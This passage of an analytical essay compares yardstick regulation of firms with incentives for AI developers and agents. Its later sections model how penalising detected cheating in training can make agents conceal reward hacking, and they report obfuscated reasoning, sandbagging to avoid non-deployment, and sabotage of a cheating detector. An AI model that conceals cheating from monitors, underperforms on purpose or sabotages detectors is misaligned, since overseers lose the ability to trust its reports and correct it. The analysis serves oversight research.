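Welfare under Shleifer's rule was barely above the 73% that perfect collusion would have produced. Potters and colleagues had expected more collusion under this rule because a student earned only 144 points a round by competing and 400 by colluding. Under the average rule, competing already earned 353. Offers to cooperate may also have been easier to recognise under Shleifer's rule, because a student who chose a high cost helped only the other player. Collusion weakened in the last few rounds, when the students had less to lose by breaking it.

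The payment formula for the five developers has the same structure as Shleifer's rule, and it would leave them with nothing on average. To give developers more to lose, the payer could add a flat annual payment that any developer caught colluding would forfeit.

A later experiment produced results more favorable to Shleifer's rule. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, used groups of two or three firms, often of unequal size, and let the players chat before each round. Across all groups, prices averaged 9.71 under Shleifer's rule and 10.32 under an average weighted by firm size, although the difference was only weakly significant. Groups colluded fully in 53% of rounds under both rules. With two equal firms, as in the earlier experiment, Shleifer's rule again led to slightly higher prices, but the difference could easily have been due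 to chance.

The two experiments disagree about which rule is better, but collusion was common under Shleifer's rule in both. In the later experiment, firms under that rule would have charged 1 if they competed and 12 if they colluded. They charged 9.71 on average, much closer to the collusive price. The students chatted anonymously and ran no risk of prosecution, so they were probably more willing to collude than real companies. But leading AI developers also meet the same few rivals year after year, and they have far more money at stake.

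Dijkstra and colleagues also tested a rule that set everyone's price at the lowest cost in the group, and players colluded fully in 92% of rounds. Judging every AI developer against the safest one has a similar flaw. If the payment depends on the gap between a developer's count and the lowest count, the leader gets the same payment however much further it improves.

### Gaming the comparison itself

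Firms can also game the way a regulator compares them. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2003), in *Strategic Behaviour under Regulation Benchmarking*, surveyed eight electricity regulators. Some had seen companies move costs from their competitive businesses into their regulated ones. One utility, formed by merging three others, changed its position on whether the regulator should treat it as one company or three.

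Jamasb and colleagues then simulated such tactics with data on 28 electricity distributors in the north-eastern United States. Their simulated regulator scored each company against the most efficient ones and gave it five years to bring its costs down to the efficient level. The regulator capped the required cuts at about 8% a year, plus a little extra for general progress.

In one simulation, a company inflated its costs by 10% just before the review. Its efficiency score fell from 67.6% to 61.4%, as it should have, but the company could still recover $31.9 million more from customers over the five years because the regulator had started from the inflated costs. The most efficient companies could keep the whole 10% because they had no efficiency gap to close. The least efficient could too, because they already faced the maximum cut.

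Shleifer's original rule would have prevented this, because a company's own costs wouldn't have affected its price. A payer could easily make the same mistake with AI developers by comparing how much each has *improved* since last year. A developer could then gain by making last year look bad, for example by reporting every trivial incident that year and using a stricter definition of an incident afterwards.

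Merging two of the companies in the simulation raised the costs they could recover by $58.5 million, or 10.1%, without making either more efficient. It also affected companies outside the merger, with one gaining $2.9 million and another losing $1.5 million. After an electricity merger, Britain's energy regulator valued the information it lost by having one fewer company to compare at £32 million, and reduced the merged firms' revenue accordingly over five years.

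New entrants can distort a comparison too. If a sixth developer with 100 incidents joins the five above, the average of C's rivals rises from 40 to 52. C then earns $12 million without changing anything. The payer should therefore fix the comparison group in advance and count newcomers only from the next period.

### When the regulator can't keep its promises

The developers in the previous section hide how cheaply they can improve because they expect the regulator to use that knowledge against them. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, 2003) proves that a regulator can solve this problem by comparing firms, as long as what the firms privately know is at least somewhat correlated. This works even if the regulator can't make any long-term promises.

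Suppose two developers each know whether safety improvements are cheap or expensive for them, and 80% of the time the answer is the same for both. A developer for which they are cheap could gain $6 million over the coming years by claiming they are expensive. The regulator offers a bet to any developer that makes this claim. It gets $2 million if its rival also reports expensive improvements, and pays $8 million if its rival reports cheap ones. If the rival is honest, the bet is worth:

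**honest developer: 0.8 × $2 million − 0.2 × $8 million = $0**

**lying developer: 0.2 × $2 million − 0.8 × $8 million = −$6 million**

In later years the regulator will still use what it learns, but it has already taken back what a developer would gain by lying. An honest developer loses nothing on average.

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that this works with any correlation, however weak, but the bonuses and penalties can become very large. If the two developers matched only 55% of the time, the regulator would have to offer a $27 million bonus and a $33 million penalty to deter the same lie. An honest developer would then have a 45% chance of losing $33 million. If the law limits penalties, the regulator may need long-term contracts after all. Two developers could also lie together, and each would collect the $2 million bonus on top of the $6 million. It would be hard to persuade any legislature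 to gamble with safety payments like this, so the theorem is mostly useful for showing how much information a rival's report contains.

*Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (Meyer and Vickers, 1997) shows that comparison can also make the ratchet effect worse when a payer uses rivals' results to learn more about a firm and then adjusts that firm's target. Suppose half the variation in developers' safety scores comes from lasting ability and half from luck. A payer that sees only one developer's score should raise its estimate of that developer's ability by half a point for each extra point scored.

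A rival's score changes how much the payer should infer from a developer's own score. If the two developers share the same luck but their abilities are unrelated, the rival's score helps the payer separate luck from ability, so the payer should raise its estimate of the developer's ability by two thirds of a point for each extra point the developer scores. If the developers have the same ability and separate luck, the payer relies partly on the rival's score, and the figure falls to one third. Under the formula for the ratchet effect, with a discount rate of 10%, the developer would keep 13% of its reward when luck is shared and 23% when ability is shared, compared with 17% without the comparison. Shared luck is a main reason for comparing firms, so a payer that compares them should promise not to use a developer's own score to set its target.

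### Few firms, different products and unequal detection

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so each has a large effect on the others' payments and can easily watch what they do. Their products also differ, since one company may mostly sell a chatbot while another runs agents with access to customers' computers. The payer can adjust for some of this by comparing incidents per million runs among agents with similar permissions. But a developer can then improve its rate by adding runs in which nothing could go wrong. A developer with 40 incidents in a million runs would halve its rate by adding another million of these.

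Unequal detection is a worse problem, because a developer that notices few of its incidents takes money from those that look harder. Suppose each of the five developers has 100 incidents. Four detect and report 60 each, and the fifth detects and reports 20. The fifth earns $40 million, and the others lose $10 million each. An outsider would have to measure every developer's detection rate before the payer could use these counts. It would be simpler to compare only results that one outsider has produced for every developer, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it counted unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

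Even a perfect comparison shows only which developers are safer than others. If all five developers are dangerous, the least dangerous still gets the largest reward. Where an accident could be catastrophic, the payer also needs a fixed limit that every developer must meet.

### What public ratings measure

Two well-known ratings already compare AI developers, though neither carries a financial reward. One is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. Since that summer, OpenAI had risen from a C and Google DeepMind from a C− to a C, while Anthropic's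 grade had not changed. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence.

Because the experts grade against a standard, they can give every company a poor mark, which a purely relative scheme can't do. But much of their evidence comes from the companies. A developer can raise its grade by publishing a policy or answering more questions, which may not make its models safer.

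The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. These changes are hard to interpret. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which revealed information that had not been public. In 2025 they changed some of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A company paid according to its lead over the average could have gained because the newcomers' lower scores reduced that average, even if it disclosed nothing more.

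In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. Most of the largest developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. If so, a public ranking may push companies to avoid the lowest scores without giving them much reason to improve further.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

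Some developers have tied their own safety rules to what their rivals do. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

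A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones makes some sense. If anyone can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, the developer's own safeguards prevent less harm. But if every developer adopts such a clause, a single careless release could lower the requirements at all of them. Each developer would also be judging its rival's safeguards with limited knowledge of the rival's system and a commercial interest in the answer. An outside body could make that judgement instead, and the clause could expire once the rival fixed the problem.

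### Letting rivals test each other

A comparison also gives developers a reason to check each other's claims. In the example with five developers, a developer earns $250,000 by exposing an incident that a rival has hidden, because the rival's count rises by one. An auditor hired by the rival has no such incentive.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. No money depended on the results, which both companies published that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions when it tested whether they made up facts. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but made more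 mistakes.

Which developer did better on a test can depend on the scoring. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 20 correctly and gets 10 wrong. Another refuses 10, answers 60 correctly and gets 30 wrong. The first makes a third as many errors, but the second gives three times as many correct answers. If rivals choose the tests, each can choose a measure that favors its own model, so the payer should set the scoring before anyone sees the results.

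Rivals paid to find faults may exaggerate them or quietly agree not to look too hard. An outsider can catch exaggeration by repeating any test that would change a payment. To discourage such agreements, the outsider can plant a few known faults in the systems under test and check whether the rival reports them.

### The antitrust dispute

Any comparison requires some cooperation between developers, if only to count incidents in the same way. But competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly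 supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). For a yardstick scheme, guidance may be enough. Developers could safely be allowed to share attack methods, warnings and safeguards, which help each of them prevent harm. They have no similar need to discuss how much they plan to spend on safety or how many incidents they expect to report, and discussing those plans would let them collude.

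The payer can reduce the need for such conversations by defining what counts as an incident and collecting each developer's figures separately. It can publish all the figures on the same day so nobody can adjust a report after seeing a rival's. These steps won't prevent tacit collusion over several years, since the students in the first experiment colluded without talking. The payer would still need random samples taken by an outsider to find out whether a fall in everyone's reported incidents was real.

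## Rewarding AI agents for honest reports of their own conduct

AI agents also face something like an incentive scheme. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to repeat whatever scored well. Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches may stop the agent from cheating or only lead it to hide the cheating. Hochberg works out when each outcome is likely and compares penalties with two alternatives.

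### When a penalty favours concealment

In the model, some tasks are solvable and others are impossible, perhaps because they contain a mistake. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task can't be solved. A coding agent might cheat by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. Cheating counts as concealed if the monitor detects it less often than open cheating, whether or not the agent intended to hide it.

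An agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task, whether it solves the task or cheats. Cheating reduces its payoff by k, and concealing the cheating reduces it by a further c. Before the developer introduces a penalty, the payoff is 1 − k for open cheating and 1 − k − c for concealed cheating, so the agent has no incentive to conceal it.

Now the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. The monitor detects open cheating with probability D and concealed cheating with probability d, so the expected payoffs become:

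**open cheating: 1 − D − k**

**concealed cheating: 1 − d − k − c**

The second is larger than the first when:

**D − d > c**

On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so the penalty ends cheating only if cheating earns less than nothing. When concealment is the better way to cheat, this requires 1 − d − k − c to be negative, or:

**d > 1 − c − k**

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating. Cheating earns a reward of 1 if undetected and 0 if detected, minus 0.05 for cheating and another 0.05 for concealing it. Concealment lowers the chance of detection by 0.5, ten times the deduction for concealing. The expected reward is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.50 for concealed cheating, so training moves the agent towards concealment. On 1,000 impossible tasks where the agent always cheats, the monitor flags about 900 cases if the cheating is open and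 about 400 if it is concealed. The developer sees flagged cases fall by 56%, but the agent cheats as often as before.

A monitor that caught every case of open cheating wouldn't help, because the agent has already stopped cheating openly. To end the cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cases. If it caught 80%, concealed cheating would still yield 0.10.

The penalty helps somewhat on solvable tasks. If honest work reduces the value of solving a task by 0.3, to 0.70, it is worth less than the 0.95 that open cheating earned before the penalty but more than the 0.50 that concealed cheating earns after it, so an agent that is confident it can solve the task goes back to working honestly. If the agent is unsure, honest work is worth 0.70 multiplied by the chance that the task is solvable, and concealed cheating earns more once the chance that the task is impossible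 exceeds about 29%.

The July attack on Hugging Face involved many tasks of this kind. OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking benchmark with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their internal message board. This supports the idea that impossible tasks encourage cheating. It doesn't show that training had taught the agents to conceal cheating, and Hochberg notes that in their reasoning they openly discussed tampering with records.

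A penalty can also appear to work for a while, because concealed cheating is usually rare at first. The time concealed cheating takes to overtake open cheating is proportional to the logarithm of their initial ratio, so it only doubles if open cheating starts out a million times as common instead of a thousand times.

A developer could make the penalty larger than the reward, as a regulator does by adding a fine to a refund. In the example, the fine would have to exceed 1.25 times the reward to cancel an expected gain of 0.50, because the agent would incur it only 40% of the time. But if the monitor detects only 5% of concealed cheating, the fine would have to exceed 17 times the reward. The developer can't tell from the monitor's flags which detection rate is right. And if the monitor flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough.

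### Removing the reward for cheating

A developer can avoid the problem by making sure cheating earns nothing even when nobody detects it. It could lock the test files, score programs on tests the agent never sees, and remove the impossible tasks. In the example, open cheating would then lose 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.10, so concealment would be the worst choice on every task.

Whenever a monitor finds cheating, Hochberg recommends making it the priority to repair the flaw that allowed it, but this approach has two weaknesses. Cheating fades slowly when it has little downside for the agent, and developers mostly repair the flaws that their monitors reveal. A series of repairs could therefore leave behind the cheating that the monitors can't detect.

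### Paying for reports of failure

The developer can also keep the penalty and reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved. After the July attack, OpenAI announced that it is expanding graders that similarly reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The table compares the three responses, with a reward of 0.8 for a correct report:

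| | No response | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty plus paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reporting an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Rewarding reports gives agents a new way to cheat, because an agent could earn 0.80 by calling a solvable task impossible instead of 0.70 by solving it. The developer therefore has to check some of the reports and give no reward for false ones. If the agent knows that a task is solvable, checking just over 12.5% of reports is enough, because at 12.5% a false report would earn an average of 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70, the same as solving the task.

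Choosing the share to check is harder when the agent isn't sure. Under Hochberg's formulas, the most rewarding action in the example depends on how likely the task is to be impossible:

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly | Cheats in a concealed way | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 7% | Never | Above 7% |
| 52.5% | Below 29% | Never | Above 29% |
| 100% | Below 29% | Between 29% and 62.5% | Above 62.5% |

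If there are too few checks, the agent gives up on tasks it could probably have solved. But too many checks lead it back to cheating on some tasks, because a mistaken report gets as little reward as a dishonest one. The best share to check depends on how much reward the agent can expect from concealed cheating, which depends on a detection rate the developer doesn't know.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested random checks on one AI agent's reports to another. The first agent proposed financial trades and made specific claims about their risks, and the second audited some of the claims before deciding whether to approve each trade. The paper's condition for deterring false reports is the one used earlier for firms, adjusted for the cost of producing the reports. The auditor approved few bad trades at every level of auditing, which is encouraging but makes it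 hard to tell how much the audits contributed. The agents also followed written instructions and received no training, so they could not learn to exploit light auditing.

The timing of rewards for reporting may matter as much as the amount of checking. Hochberg simulated a single neural network that learned about both solvable and impossible tasks. When the reward for reporting failure and the penalty for cheating were introduced together, concealed cheating survived to the end of training in about half of the runs with a simple training method, and in all of them with Adam, a widely used one. On solvable tasks, a report of failure is false and earns less reward than honest work, so the network probably learned to avoid reports in general. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented concealed cheating from persisting in nearly all runs. Developers should therefore teach an agent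 to report failure before they start to penalise cheating.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. A penalty based on this reasoning can teach a model to stop writing about its cheating while it continues to cheat.

OpenAI demonstrated this in 2025. It trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model that read its reasoning flagged cheating. By Hochberg's account, a limited amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on a model's reasoning and accept somewhat worse performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

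Google applied such pressure by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

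| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted shortcuts by searching the reasoning for such words would have reported a 61% fall, while the real number probably rose by about a quarter. In the equation for reported incidents, this means the detection rate fell by roughly 69%, since 0.39 / 1.26 is 0.31. This estimate is rough because the signs in the solutions measure shortcuts only indirectly.

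In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. But at the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would still have helped to find them, though not to count them. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

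### Where the evidence is kinder to penalties

Hochberg's formulas are exact only within the model, which assumes that training runs long enough to find the most rewarding behaviour and that cheating and concealment have fixed costs. Nobody has measured those costs, or both detection rates, in a real training run. Concealment can also arise without any penalty for detected cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the problem. They did this when training penalised them for drifting too far from their original behaviour, a common way to keep training stable.

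Penalties have also worked in several experiments. In one, models trained against a less accurate lie detector learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their responses, while models trained against a more accurate one became honest. Anthropic found that penalising obvious cheating in coding tasks stopped the cheating and prevented the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed. Both results fit the condition that the monitor has to catch nearly everything.

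*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study of small coding models, is a broader experiment. It rewarded the models for passing a visible test and penalised them based on a probe that read their internal activity for signs of deception. Hochberg reanalysed the published runs, looking for models whose pass rate fell by more than 30 percentage points when additional tests were counted along with the visible one.

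| Strength of penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

A large gap doesn't prove deliberate cheating, but stronger penalties were clearly associated with smaller gaps, which is evidence against any claim that penalties usually make matters worse. However, a good probe score was weak evidence about any particular model. Of the 119 penalised runs in which the probe detected little sign of deception, 75 had a gap of more than 10 points.

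### Checking with a monitor kept out of training

To find out whether a penalty has ended cheating or hidden it, a developer can run a separate monitor that it never uses in training or in choosing which version of a model to release. Hochberg calls this the divergence test. If the separate monitor is better at detecting concealed cheating and the two are otherwise equally accurate, then:

**difference in flags = difference in detection rates × share of runs with concealed cheating**

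Suppose the training monitor detects 40% of concealed cheating and the separate monitor detects 80%. If they flag 4% and 8% of runs, the 4-point difference implies that the agent conceals cheating in 10% of runs. If cheating has stopped, both should flag almost nothing.

Agreement between the monitors is less informative than disagreement, because a model that learns to avoid one monitor can also become better at avoiding the other, and both then miss the same cheating. A model that recognises when someone is checking it could also defeat the test. The two monitors should therefore look at different evidence. For example, one could read the agent's reasoning while the other runs its program on new tests. Someone also has to measure the monitors' error rates on known examples, because if one raises more false alarms, that alone would make their results differ.

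### A separate reward for admitting misconduct

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for admitting what it did. The reward for the original task doesn't change, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. After the model answers, it gets a new instruction to write a report listing everything a good answer should have done, whether its answer did it, and any uncertainties. A judge, itself an AI model, rewards this "confession" only for honesty.

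Barak and colleagues argue that even if the judge can be fooled, telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and cheating has a 50% chance, which makes cheating the better way to earn the task reward. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but a model that cheated can point to what it did. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than lying about it.

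To test this, OpenAI asked a model to write texts with an exact number of words in each sentence, and scored them with a judge that was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, so the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, but even a poor judge can confirm a failure that a confession points out, and the confessions' accuracy kept rising to nearly 100%.

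Later tests covered kinds of misbehaviour that the training hadn't included. Training made the model more likely to say plainly that it had broken a rule, where before it might only have said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training, the model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done.

The results were worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The test's instructions said that the developer wouldn't deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After training, the share of full confessions in this test appeared to fall. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say explicitly that it had done so to stay under the limit, so an auditor wouldn't learn that the low score was deliberate.

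Models were also less likely to confess accurately when they broke a rule out of confusion than when they did so on purpose. That is better than the reverse, but it means confessions can't replace checking the work. Confessions also cover only what the instruction asks about, whereas a model's ordinary reasoning may reveal a problem nobody had thought of. In Barak and colleagues' tests of what had influenced a model's answers, a monitor that saw the confession often did worse than one that saw the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases.

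### Admissions learned from examples

Other researchers have taught models to admit misconduct by using examples instead of rewards. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) took 385 school-level questions and wrote two short dialogues for each, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong one. In both, the model replied truthfully when asked whether its answer was right. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, then gave it longer tasks with secret instructions, such as booking flights only on one airline even when they cost far more.

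The original model never admitted to having a hidden objective. After training, it almost always did, despite instructions not to, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Training raised its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were correct, from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When questioned further, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

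Practice in admitting wrong answers to school questions carried over surprisingly well. But the model carried out its secret instructions as successfully as before, so the training made the misconduct visible without reducing it. The model was also less forthcoming when asked about harm. Its instructions spelled out the secret objective, so it had something definite to report. A model that picked up an unwanted goal during training might not be able to describe it.

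In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents on examples in which they raised an alert while misbehaving. For GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of successful, undetected misconduct from 56% to 6%. Unlike a confession afterwards, a report made as the problem happens could allow a developer to intervene before the damage is done.

### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

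In both cases, someone who sees only part of the misconduct has to reward good conduct without rewarding silence. Rewarding the agent separately for its confession also follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice that people who look for incidents should not lose pay when they find one.

The reward for the report must be separate from the reward for the task. Suppose a model has earned 1 by cheating on a task, an honest confession earns another 1, and a lie earns 0.5 on average. The model ends up with 2 if it admits the cheating and 1.5 if it lies. If the developer cancelled the task reward after every admission, the model would end up with only 1 by being honest and would do better by lying.

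A regulator could not give a firm the terms that OpenAI's design gives a model, because leniency for firms that confess works only if they still pay a penalty. Under those terms, Southern California Edison would have kept its $80.7 million and received a bonus for describing how it got the money. A developer can let a model keep the reward from cheating because that reward is only a number, but training then continues to reinforce the cheating. The developer therefore needs to use the confessions to find the flaws in its tasks and remove the reward for exploiting them.

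A firm would expect to lose a profitable loophole if it reported it, so it would keep quiet in order to use it again, like the Soviet managers who held back production to avoid a harder target. But AI training usually rewards each attempt separately, so an agent gains nothing by protecting a loophole for later attempts. This advantage could disappear if a model acquired longer-term aims of its own.

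The largest difference is that a fine changes what a firm expects to earn, whereas training changes the agent itself. A firm that starts to fear detection can stop cheating the next day and start again when the auditors leave. An agent keeps what it has learned and may apply it to tasks unrelated to the original penalty. In Anthropic's experiment, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried, in 12% of trials, to sabotage a tool for detecting such cheating. Standard safety training on chat-style requests made the models behave well in similar conversations, but they still misbehaved when working as agents.

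Training can also damage the tools that outsiders rely on. If a developer penalises a model for what its reasoning reveals, later auditors who read that reasoning may detect less misconduct. A payer should ask which monitors the developer used in training and give little weight to a good result from any of them. Developers should also say, for each fix, whether they penalised the misconduct or removed the reward for it.

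Unlike regulators of firms, developers can save a copy of the model before applying a penalty, give both versions the same tasks, and have an outsider check the finished work. If the penalized version triggers half as many flags but its work contains just as much cheating, the penalty has only made the cheating harder to detect.
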